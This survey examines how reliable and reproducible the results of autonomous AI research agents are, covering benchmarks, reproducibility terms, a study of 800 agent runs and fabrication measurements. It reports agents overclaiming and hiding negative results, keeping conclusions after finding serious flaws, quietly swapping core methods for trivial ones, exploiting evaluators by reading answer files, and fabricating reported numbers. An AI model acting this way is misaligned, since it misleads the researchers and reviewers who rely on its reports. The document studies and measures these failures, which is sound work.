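# Reliability and reproducibility of results produced by autonomous AI research agents

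## What research agents do and what it means for their results to be reliable

An autonomous research agent is a system that uses a large language model to carry out scientific research and chooses the next step itself in at least one stage of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the same criterion. The definition includes a program that reads papers, proposes an experiment, writes and runs the code and drafts the manuscript. It also includes a program that only runs experiments, provided that it decides how to run them, but excludes a chatbot responding to a single prompt to summarise a dataset. Most of the evidence on the reliability of these systems comes from machine learning and other computational fields, where an outsider can inspect the code, data and logs.

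A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools, files, memory, code execution and a control loop that returns the result of each action to the model so it can choose the next one. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Researcher*, used an elaborate harness that splits the work among specialised agents. One agent gathers papers and code repositories, starting from 10 to 15 references that the user supplies. Another matches mathematical formulas to code, and others implement the algorithm and write the paper. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, used an off-the-shelf coding agent with a long instruction document and two written procedures, one for choosing a question and one for reviewing the draft. Both systems produce a complete paper.

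Producing such a paper has become cheap. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $15 for one early system. It concludes from work published up to June 2026 that AI can often produce plausible research outputs faster than it can show them to be correct.

### From robot scientists to agents that write papers

The machines that did research before language models had built-in checks on their results. Adam, a robot scientist that went into service at the end of 2005, looked for the unidentified genes that encode certain yeast enzymes. It derived hypotheses from a logical model of yeast metabolism, designed growth experiments, ran them on laboratory robots and analysed the results. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that the formal record of this work connected over 10,000 research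 elements in a tree ten levels deep. Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. Its builders then verified three of the conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature. They also found that one was wrong. Adam had assigned an enzyme to a gene whose role in regulating metabolism could equally explain the growth data, and its model could not represent that kind of regulation. Automated machine learning, which developed during the 2010s, relied on a narrower check. Programs such as Auto-WEKA (2013) searched through learning algorithms and their settings for the combination that scored best on an objective people had fixed beforehand, so the score that guided the search was usually also the test of success.

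Language-model agents loosened that tie. In 2024 the AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI and academic partners, began to generate whole machine-learning papers, which were reviewed by an LLM judge (a language model that grades or audits another system's output). In 2025 the developers of its successor selected three of the system's papers to submit to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Sakana AI describes that paper as the first fully AI-generated one to pass rigorous human peer review. However, such reviewers mostly judge the text, and only nine of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues coded release the random seeds or execution traces needed for a re-run. Some newer systems therefore add verification gates, which are checks outside the agent's control that a result must pass before it is accepted. *AutoResearchClaw*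 (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rejects a draft if a number in the results section matches no entry in a register of executed outputs. A proof checker can serve as the gate for formal proofs, but most research has no check that decisive.

### One experiment from question to written claim

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from published machine-learning papers but withheld the experimental designs and conclusions. One question was how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long input. The published answer is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the relevant document is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle. Suppose an agent sets out to discover this for itself.

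A study begins with a question, which can be faulty before any work starts because the answer may follow from definitions or from how the data were produced. The AI reviewer of one of Fujimura's studies, on weather forecasts, objected that much of the result followed from exact statistical properties of a 50-member set of forecasts. The question about position avoids this problem, since accuracy could have stayed flat. The next step is the idea, here a hunch that models neglect the middle of a long text. If the idea is false, the experiment should reveal it. The idea may also already be in the literature, in which case a well-run study of it looks like a discovery.

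The specification turns the idea into choices about which questions to ask, how many irrelevant documents to place around the relevant one, which models to test and how to measure accuracy. If the agent picks quiz questions that the models can answer from memory, the relevant document's position can hardly affect accuracy, and the curve comes out flat even if position would matter for questions that require the document. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of recurring pitfalls in automated research systems, lists unsuitable benchmarks among them and warns that a poor choice can appear legitimate until someone compares it with the research question.

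Then the agent writes the code. Suppose the plan is to move only the relevant document, but the program also draws a new set of irrelevant documents for every position. The code runs and produces a curve, but both the position and the irrelevant documents have changed between points. This code has poor implementation fidelity, which means how closely the code that ran matches the method the agent planned or described. A broader term, the implementation gap, refers to the difference between being able to propose an experiment and being able to carry it out correctly.

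The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with set limits on files, network, time and hardware. A seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, determines which documents the program draws. (In studies of agents, "seed" can also mean one of several repeated runs of a task.) Some failures at this step are obvious, such as a job that hits its time limit halfway through the positions. Others leave no error message, as when a dataset fails to download and the code carries on with invented data. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated papers with their code and execution logs. According to *VeriLoop* (2026), which cites that work, the code relied on hardcoded or simulated components in 44.6% of cases where a paper's account of an experiment did not match the code.

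After the run, a fixed program called the evaluator scores the submitted solution. In an open-ended experiment like this one, the agent may have to write the scoring rule itself, and a rule that accepts any answer containing the word "Paris" will also accept "it was not Paris". In tasks that ask for the best-performing model, the people who set the task usually supply the evaluator and withhold some data from the agent, using this held-out data only for the final score. Two typical errors in these tasks are leaks of information from the held-out data into training and specification violations, in which the agent submits a solution that raises the score by breaking the task's rules or exploiting the evaluator (for example, by reading the answer file).

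Finally, the agent writes its claim. It may draw a conclusion about language models in general after testing only one, or try six prompt formats and report only the one with the clearest U-shaped curve. It may also report a number that appears in no log. A mismatch between a paper's claims and its data, code or logs is usually called fabrication, which in this literature implies nothing about intent. The safeguard is provenance, a recorded link from each claim to the log line, file or source it is based on.

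Kong and colleagues warn that errors from early stages can grow in later ones. For example, the program with the changing documents could have a faultless run, score and write-up, and the conclusion about position would still lack support.

### Running the code again and running the agent again

Repeatability means that the same agent or team gets the same result again with the same set-up. Reproducibility means that someone else gets the same result from the original code and data. Replicability means that someone else reaches the same finding with newly written code or new data. These definitions largely follow *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery's guidance on awarding badges to papers that pass such tests. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses the terms similarly, but reserves replicability for studies that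 obtain their own data.

Other authors swap the meanings of the last two words. Barba's *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) traces the history of the swap. A geophysics group at Stanford introduced the phrase "reproducible research" in 1992 for work whose figures a colleague could regenerate with a single command. A machine-learning workshop paper swapped the two terms in 2009, with little justification, and authors in microbiology, immunology and computing adopted the swapped version. Political scientists tend to say "replication" for everything. ACM adopted the swapped meanings in 2016 and reversed them in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A "Results Replicated" badge from 2018 therefore means that another group got the result with the authors' own code, while the same badge from 2021 means that another group rebuilt the work independently.

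In a third usage, from measurement science, repeatability and reproducibility describe how precise a measurement is under stated conditions, so both are matters of degree (*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, 2021). This usage is helpful for agents because their runs often agree only some of the time.

All these definitions assume that the researcher is separate from the computation. When the researcher is an agent, it can also be re-run. Someone can re-run the code by executing the scripts the agent left behind, or re-run the agent by giving the same model and harness the same instructions. Re-running the agent starts the whole investigation over, with new decisions about design, code and interpretation.

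Fujimura's study shows how far the two can diverge. After a pilot, Fujimura froze the system and reported five consecutive runs, the pilot included, with identical instructions, procedures, models and settings. Each run had to leave a single entry point, a command that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling any AI model. A reviewer from a different model family used it to re-run every first draft and obtained the reported numbers all five times. But the five runs had produced five different studies:

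- whether satellite data can screen for changes in tree cover
- how far published forecast summaries constrain the chance that several places exceed a temperature threshold together
- how to re-sample locations in order to estimate changes in Swiss crop diversity
- how the placement of training points affects the mapping of small wetlands
- whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water regimes

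Re-running the tree-cover paper's code should reproduce its numbers, but the agent would probably write a paper on a different topic if it were run again.

Some of this spread is intended, because the instructions let the agent choose the question. Fixing the question and the data reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed the same simulated samples three times. With three of the models, two runs of the same agent reached different yes-or-no conclusions in 12% to 20% of cases. Another model, Qwen3-32B, was far less consistent, with all three runs agreeing on only 45% of the samples that contained no real effect and only 15% of those that contained a weak one. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which presents a self-improving research agent, states that re-running a session will produce different proposals,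 but each solution is published with a program that verifies it, so anyone can check the results without the harness.

Re-running an agent's code and re-running the agent itself test different things. A successful re-run of the code makes it unlikely that the numbers were invented or that they depended on one particular machine. Finding out how often the agent would reach the same conclusion requires running the agent several times. Agreement among those runs is weaker evidence than agreement among independent laboratories, because every run uses the same model and may repeat the same mistake.

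### Four properties to keep apart

A result can have any one of the following four properties without the others. Much of the disagreement about how well research agents perform comes from measuring one property and drawing conclusions about another.

Agents have become good at producing code that runs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers, while people stepped in for little more than logistics. The human experts who read the papers objected instead to problems such as sweeping generalisations from limited experiments.

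For a result to be reliable, the code must do what the paper describes. In an ablation study, a researcher removes one component of a method and measures how much performance drops. If the agent's two versions of the program are identical, the experiment still runs and produces a full table of results, but it compares the method with itself. Liu and colleagues consider this likely enough that their system checks for identical ablations before it uses any computing time.

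The experiment tests the claim. Another FIRE-Bench task asked whether language models show racial bias when they read clinical notes. The original researchers removed every racial indicator from each note, put back a single label, and compared the predictions for otherwise identical texts. The agents skipped the removal and inserted labels into notes that still contained demographic clues, so nobody could tell which of the two had moved the predictions. They did so in every run. Two of the four agents scored zero each time, a perfectly repeatable failure. (These agents used models from 2025, and current ones may do better.)

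In Fujimura's study of wetland water regimes, the reported results matched the agent's run. The reviewer regenerated the first draft byte for byte, and refitted models gave exactly the archived predictions. The agent had also run control tests with shuffled satellite data, which changed the results as much as the real data did. Yet its abstract presented the improvement from the satellite data without the qualification required by a rule the agent had written before seeing any results. The agent restated the main result only after the review, and conceded that it had not established any gain from the satellite data.

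## How much of the failure lies in the idea and how much in the implementation

When an agent's study fails, the idea may have been wrong or the agent may have tested it badly. Choosing ideas more carefully would help with the first problem, and better code and checks would help with the second. A bad test may also make a good idea look wrong. In 2025 the usual explanation for failure was poor implementation. By 2026 agents could get most of their code to run, and studies that tried to separate the two causes pointed to work that falls between having an idea and implementing it, such as choosing an experiment that can settle the question and changing course when the results look wrong.

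### The 2025 case for implementation

By 2025, leading language models scored nearly full marks on short programming exercises but much lower on five benchmarks that resemble research work.

| Benchmark | What the agent had to do | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Train models for machine-learning competitions | o1-preview | 16.9% |
| PaperBench | Replicate machine-learning papers from scratch | o1 | 26.0% |
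| SciReplicate-Bench | Write code for algorithms described in language-processing papers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% |
| ML-Dev-Bench | Complete machine-learning development tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0% |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce published results from the original code and data | GPT-4o | 55.6% |

PaperBench also indicated where the work broke down, because it separately scores writing the code, running it and matching the published results. OpenAI's o1 earned 43.4% of the marks for writing code. For the two later steps, advocates of the implementation view cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earned 1.8% for running the code and 0.7% for matching the results. Because these figures come from two models, they don't show how much a single system's score fell between steps. They are consistent with agents that could write plausible components but seldom got a whole experiment to work.

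The other main evidence came from 28 papers produced by five research agents. DeepReviewer-14B, an LLM judge trained to review papers, rated them from 1 to 10, where 6 means acceptable. The five systems' average scores ranged from 2.3 to 4.6, and the judge found experimental weaknesses in all 28 papers.

None of this evidence compares implementation with ideas. PaperBench, SciReplicate-Bench and CORE-Bench give the agent an idea that people have already had and tested, so a low score shows poor implementation but doesn't measure the quality of the agent's own ideas. Implementation can be the main bottleneck only if those ideas are good, and the machine reviews cast doubt on that. The same judge flagged doubtful novelty in 25 of the 28 papers and theoretical weaknesses in 24. Its category of experimental weakness also includes badly designed experiments, which even perfect code would not fix.

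The scores are also out of date, because they describe models from 2024 and early 2025. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that agents can now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago. Measuring how much the ideas matter requires holding the implementation constant.

### Human experts implement both kinds of idea

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with people as the implementers. They started from ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by human experts and the others by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forty-three researchers each chose their preferred topics, then received a random idea from those topics without knowing whether a human or the agent had written it. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea.

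The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets and baselines but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know the source of the ideas either, scored the finished projects. Reviewers in an earlier study had already scored the written proposals for these ideas, so every idea had scores from before and after implementation.

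| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on every measure. The difference between the finished projects is much less certain. It is statistically significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but the reviews aren't independent, because four or five reviewers scored each project. When each idea counts once, the difference isn't significant on any measure. The study therefore shows that reviewers overrated the AI ideas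 as proposals, but it doesn't establish that these ideas were worse than the human ones.

Differences in implementation are unlikely to explain the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores. Reviewers rated how faithfully each project followed its idea, and the averages were almost equal (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas). Average ratings for code quality were the same, and the implementers made about three changes per idea in both groups. In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the implementers used automatic scoring instead of the proposed human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, to save time and money. When Si and colleagues excluded those six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further.

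The information available to reviewers changed most. Reviewers of the proposals often scored an idea on the assumption that its method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, the missing baselines and how much computing the method needed. One AI idea, a technique for making a model's replies more empathetic, lost marks because it did little better than a basic instruction to be empathetic. On most measures, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its score as a finished project, so choosing ideas by how promising they sound is unreliable.

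The study covers a model that is now old and one narrow kind of idea, which a person could test within three months. Human ideas averaged only 3.97 overall even when experts implemented them, so good implementation did not turn most human or AI ideas into strong papers.

### A program implements the ideas

Human implementers are too slow and expensive for testing ideas by the hundred. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an automated system. A language model proposed ideas in plain English for two tasks with numerical scores. One was to improve a standard method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, and the other was to train a small language model to a fixed standard in less time. For each idea, a second model (or the same one in another role) wrote ten versions of the code changes in parallel and revised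 any that did not fit the existing code. The system ran the first version that fit.

One comparison from this study isolates the effect of implementation. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas, 84% produced a valid result on the mathematics problem and 90% on the training-time problem. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, the figures fell to 42% and 78%. On the mathematics problem, then, whether about four in ten of the ideas were tested at all depended only on which model implemented them.

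Even these completion rates overstate how well the system implemented the ideas. It checked that the changes fitted the program and that the run returned a result, but a run could count as complete even if the code didn't do what the idea described.

Most of the ideas that ran did not help. In the search for better mathematics training, ideas that changed the algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5% accuracy, depending on the model that proposed them, compared with 48.0% for the unmodified method. The best idea reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On the other problem, the best idea cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but human experts had reached 2.1 minutes. A search like this can succeed even when many ideas are bad or their implementations fail, because only the best-scoring idea matters,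 but either problem can make a single study of a single idea fail.

The same experiments also show that poor implementation can make the ideas themselves worse, because a model trained on scores that don't separate failed ideas from failed code will learn to prefer ideas that are easy to code. Si and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas by rewarding it with the score each idea achieved. An idea whose code failed earned zero, the same as a worthless idea. Code for ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often, probably because those ideas were more complex, and the model's reasoning grew shorter as training went on. For the training-time problem, the number of ideas that were versions of two simple changes rose from 51 in a batch of 128 at the start to 119 by the end. The average score rose, but the best score did not.

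### Working code and rejected papers

Both of those problems came with a score that the system could use to check whether it was improving. Much research has no such score, and there the engineering can succeed while the study fails. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested this with "shadow evaluations". The research team took the central question from each of two conference submissions that were not yet public and gave it to an agent. The researchers who had written the submissions then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for.

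Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional GPU credits. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on tabular data scored 1. Engineering problems were not the obstacle. The agents did not get stuck on errors they could not resolve, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures before the experiment had expected them to. The only problem the agents could not fix themselves was a bug in the harness.

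The expert reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they tested these hypotheses on small datasets, many of them synthetic or hand-picked, and dropped them after disappointing results. In the study of tabular data, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

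The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but these warnings did not help much. In about fifteen rounds of review, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over with a different approach. The team repeated the tabular study with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent most of its model budget trying out hypotheses and had little left to test the one it chose.

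Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the questions. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Even so, the two cases show that an agent can start from sensible hypotheses, finish the engineering and still produce a study that does not answer its question.

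The research group Epoch AI tested agents on a task where the final result is easier to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a model must try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen. In the first version, the human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

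These percentages reflect both the idea and its implementation, so a good technique with a bug can produce the same small gain as a poor technique implemented correctly. Two newer models that already knew of the human technique did better but still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that knowing the right idea helps but is not always enough.

Agents do much better when they can measure progress at every step. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted model behaviour, including deception and excessive flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one in about 30 minutes on a single GPU and kept improving their scores. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. When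 the agents began from the researchers' ideas instead of their own, they did no better.

That last result is evidence that ideas are not the bottleneck, at least for this kind of task. It supports only a limited conclusion, though, because an agent that can test one variation after another against a benchmark soon moves away from its starting point. The quality of the first idea therefore matters less than it would in a study with one large experiment. Eight hours is also a short time for a person to develop a training method.

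### What goes wrong across 800 runs

Most benchmarks, such as ResearchClawBench, score only the final output, so they cannot show at which stage a study failed. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore examined everything the agents left behind, including their code, data and logs. Their dataset, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks from published science in seven domains, 30 of which have a measurable target. Each task gives the agent the earlier findings and the open question, but not the published paper's method or answer. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs.

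Human experts read complete runs and noted every kind of failure they saw until new runs produced no new kinds. This gave 45 failure patterns in four groups. An LLM judge with access to all the files then checked each run for each pattern. It recorded 12,712 hits, or about 16 per run, counting each pattern at most once per run. The last column of the table below is calculated from the number of patterns in each group and the group's share of all hits.

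| Group of failures | Examples | Number of patterns | Share of all hits | Average share of runs with each pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific integrity | Hiding negative results, testing a model on its own synthetic output | 13 | 33.5% | 41% |
| Grounding | Conclusions that the method does not support, code that departs from the stated method | 12 | 31.0% | 41% |
| Depth and adaptability | Narrow searches, leaving known flaws in place | 13 | 27.6% | 34% |
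| Engineering | Crashes, numerical errors, plans too large for the available resources | 7 | 7.9% | 18% |

Engineering patterns account for only 7.9% of the hits, partly because the list contains fewer of them. If all 45 patterns were equally common, the engineering group would receive about 16% of the hits. The last column adjusts for the difference in group size, and engineering patterns are still about half as common as the others.

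The most frequent pattern is that the agent finds a serious flaw in its own work and reports the conclusion anyway. The judge found this in 660 runs, or 82.5%. In one run, an agent asked whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast the energy use of a building's heating and cooling system better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything and was hardly better than always predicting the average. The agent noticed this and called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its own review of the paper. Retraining the network or adding a simpler comparison would have taken about one line of code, but the agent did neither and opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

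Fei and colleagues conclude that current models lack a habit of checking their work and acting on what they find. They attribute this weakness to the models rather than the harnesses because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations. Their design gives this inference weak support, because six of the eight models shared one harness and the other two each ran in their own, so no model ran in two harnesses. None of these systems required the agent to change its report after a bad review. A rule that blocks a report until the agent has dealt with the flaw might therefore remove much of the problem without a better model, but the study does not settle this.

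The 82.5% figure also calls for some caution. On 50 runs that experts had labelled by hand, the judge found about 81% of the failures, and about 85% of those it flagged were correct. Fei and colleagues do not publish these figures for individual patterns, and they have less confidence in the group on depth and adaptability, which includes unrepaired flaws. The dataset also has no human projects for comparison. Human researchers publish papers with known weaknesses too, but probably would not leave a broken baseline in the abstracts of four out of five papers.

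### How the answer depends on what counts as implementation

In 72.1% of the runs, the agent's code differed fundamentally from the method it claimed to use. Many people would call this a failure of implementation, because the agent did not carry out its plan. Fei and colleagues classify it under grounding, not engineering, because they group failures by what they take to be the underlying cause, and here the agent described work it did not do.

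Counting this one pattern as an implementation failure raises implementation's share of all hits from 7.9% to about 12%. Circular tests or similar shortcuts, such as checking a model against data it produced, appear in 69.0% of runs. Counting these too raises the share to about 17%, and adding experiments that do not test the stated hypothesis, which appear in 52.5% of runs, raises it to about 20%. In one such run, the task was to estimate how a risk factor affects the rate at which patients develop heart disease over time. The agent generated data that recorded only whether each patient had the disease, so no analysis of the data could have given the answer.

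That last failure shows that dividing failures into idea and implementation is too coarse. The idea was reasonable and the code ran, but the specification that connected them was wrong. The agents in FIRE-Bench that skipped removing racial indicators from clinical notes failed at the same step. Because of such failures, people who agree about what happened in every run may still disagree about the main bottleneck. Those who call everything after the hypothesis "implementation" will conclude that implementation is still the main bottleneck, while those who use the word only for getting code to run will conclude that this bottleneck has largely gone.

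These percentages show how often each kind of failure was recorded, not how much it contributed to wrong conclusions. A crash that ruins a whole study and a missing significance test both count as one hit. One mistake can also produce several hits. If an agent describes a method that its code never carries out, the judge may record a gap between method and code, a claim that nobody can trace to a log, and a conclusion that the method does not support. To learn how much each kind of failure contributes, researchers would have to repair one kind, leave the rest alone and see how many conclusions changed. Swapping GPT-5 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet as implementer comes close to this, but that experiment measured only whether the code finished.

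Comparing the rates for different stages is still informative. Each figure in this table is the share of the 800 runs in which the judge found the pattern.

| Stage | A frequent failure at this stage | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing a measure that does not reflect the research goal | 68.1% |
| Searching the literature | Stopping too early | 54.9% |
| Writing and running code | Code that departs from the stated method | 72.1% |
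| Interpreting results | Conclusions that the method does not support | 77.5% |
| Writing the paper | Overclaiming and leaving out negative results | 78.1% |
| Reviewing the work | Finding a serious flaw and not repairing it | 82.5% |

Failures are frequent at every stage, so improving only the ideas or only the programming would still leave most of these runs with faults. The agent can overlook a planning mistake when it interprets the results and again when it reviews the study, so the rising figures towards the end do not mean that the later stages are harder.

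### What a null result reveals about an idea

Unreliable implementation also makes it harder to measure how good the ideas are. One agent in AutoResearchEval trained a robot-vision system to work out how to grip objects. It shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained for 12 passes through the data, whereas the published study used images of 4,056 by 3,040 pixels and 139 passes. The agent's system gripped objects successfully 0% of the time, compared with 82% to 91% in the published study, and the agent concluded that its hypothesis was false. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks.

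A calculation with made-up but plausible numbers shows how much such tests can mislead. Suppose 30% of an agent's ideas work. If an idea works and the code implements it correctly, the experiment shows a gain 80% of the time. If the idea doesn't work or the code implements it incorrectly, the experiment still shows a gain 5% of the time, by chance.

The first hypothetical agent always implements ideas faithfully in code. It tests 1,000 ideas, of which 300 work. The tests show no gain for 60 of the ideas that work and 665 of the 700 that don't. An idea that shows no gain therefore still has a 60 in 725 chance, or about 8%, of working.

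If the code is faithful only 60% of the time, half of the 300 working ideas show a gain (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5) and 150 show none. As before, 665 of the bad ideas show no gain. An idea with a null result now has a 150 in 815 chance of working, or about 18%. The experiment costs the same but provides much weaker evidence against the idea. Faulty code is responsible for 114 of the 150 working ideas that showed no gain, or about three-quarters.

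| Test | Chance that the idea works after a null result |
|---|---|
| No test | 30% |
| Code faithful 30% of the time | 25% |
| Code always faithful, but the experiment is so small that it detects a real gain only 30% of the time | 24% |
| Code faithful 60% of the time | 18% |
| Two independent implementations, each faithful 60% of the time | 11% |
| Code always faithful | 8% |

The third row matches the shadow evaluations, where the code worked but the experiments were too small. A small experiment can make an idea as hard to judge as unfaithful code can. The fifth row assumes that someone writes the second implementation from scratch, because running the same faulty program again would produce the same null result and add almost no information.

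The effect grows when an agent drops each of several ideas after a single test, as the agent in the tabular study did with its six approaches. With the same made-up numbers, and assuming that the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of six abandoned ideas works is about 40% if the code always implements them faithfully and about 70% if it does so 60% of the time. An observer who saw only the six null results might conclude that the agent has poor ideas.

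Under these assumptions, unfaithful code weakens positive results less. When an experiment shows a gain, the chance that the idea works is 87% if the code is always faithful and 81% if it is faithful 60% of the time. The 81% assumes that unfaithful code rarely produces a gain, but code that leaks test answers into training, or compares a new method with a broken baseline, readily produces one. If unfaithful code showed a gain 20% of the time, whether or not the idea worked, the 81% would fall to 69%.

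## How the code comes to differ from the method described

In most of the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent's code departed from its stated method. Some departures occur because the description leaves out a decision that the programmer then has to make. Others occur when the description is clear but the agent cannot or does not follow it and substitutes something simpler.

### What a research idea leaves open

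Every description of a method leaves some choices to the programmer, and most of them hardly matter. A gap is serious when two competent programmers could follow the same text and build materially different methods, and nothing shows which one the author meant. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAmbig*, looked for such gaps in the 24 AI-written proposals that researchers had implemented for Si and colleagues' comparison of human and AI ideas. Seven proposals had one. The implementers had made the missing decision themselves, and it appeared only in their final papers or code. One proposal, for example, called for sorting sentences into low, medium and high confidence but gave no thresholds. The implementers chose them after looking at some initial outputs.

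The true number may be higher than seven because a language model did the first search, and language models are poor at finding these gaps. The model could also report at most one gap per proposal.

In another example from the same work, an undefined term could lead two careful programmers to run different experiments. A machine-learning paper tested a "mixture of experts", a network layer that contains several subnetworks (the experts) and uses only some of them for each piece of text. In this case, the layer used one shared expert and selected two others. The paper called for a comparison with an ordinary layer that had as many parameters as the mixture's "activated parameters", but it did not define that term. The original researchers meant the parameters of all three experts, but a programmer following the text could count only the two selected ones. If the experts are equally large,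 that programmer's comparison layer would be a third smaller than intended. A smaller layer usually performs worse, so the mixture would look better than it would in the intended comparison.

Ma and colleagues tested whether 13 language models could find such gaps, using 163 real ones from reproducibility reports and from questions programmers had posted about published code. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the right gap in 40.5% of cases when it only had to describe the missing decision. When it also had to classify the gap correctly, it scored 9.6%, compared with 52% for human experts on a smaller sample. Once the missing decision was known, in about 80% of cases the model produced a question that would settle the matter, so the main difficulty is noticing that a decision is missing.

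An agent that doesn't notice a missing detail will guess it, and the program may run anyway. Ma and colleagues took 20 components from the implemented projects, removed one important detail from each description and had GPT-5.6 Sol write the code. Seventy percent of the programs ran, but only 30% implemented the missing detail as intended. At least 40% therefore ran but did something else, so a successful run is weak evidence that the code follows the intended method. With the detail restored, 95% ran and 90% were faithful. The 30% is a poor measure of the model's programming skill, since the model had no way of knowing the missing detail.

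An agent can depart from a method even when the description is complete. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, gave an agent a structured list of the required components, data, baselines and measures for each of 30 machine-learning experiments it had to reproduce. In five runs the agent replaced the core method with something trivial, and in six it changed the experimental set-up without reporting it. One experiment required a program that generates answers from retrieved documents. The generator failed to compile, so the agent used simple string matching instead, which produced the expected scores without any training. Yu and colleagues count 17 of the 30 runs as flawed, but that total is harder to interpret because 16 of the 17 include experiments the agent left unfinished.

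### Comparing a paper's numbers with its code

FabScore, the tool that Hui Chen and colleagues built, measures how often finished papers differ from their code. It uses a coding agent, which works in four stages:

1. The agent extracts the paper's claims, meaning every numerical result in the tables and results sections, plus every figure. It ignores statements without numbers and settings such as the number of training rounds.
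2. It reads the code and any saved logs. This settles some claims immediately, for example when the paper names one model and the code loads another.
3. It runs the code for claims that it could not settle by reading.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

Hui Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers and extracted 6,978 claims.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
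| Verified | The code, the logs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files | No relevant code exists | 28.8%, together with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | Relevant files exist but do not settle the claim | See above |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper's | 16.8% |
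| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from what the code produces | 3.0% |

In total, 21.2% of the claims were fabricated, or about 30% of those that FabScore could settle. A claim with several mismatches receives only the label for the earliest one, in the order data, experiment, result, so some claims counted as experiment fabrications may also misreport what the code produced.

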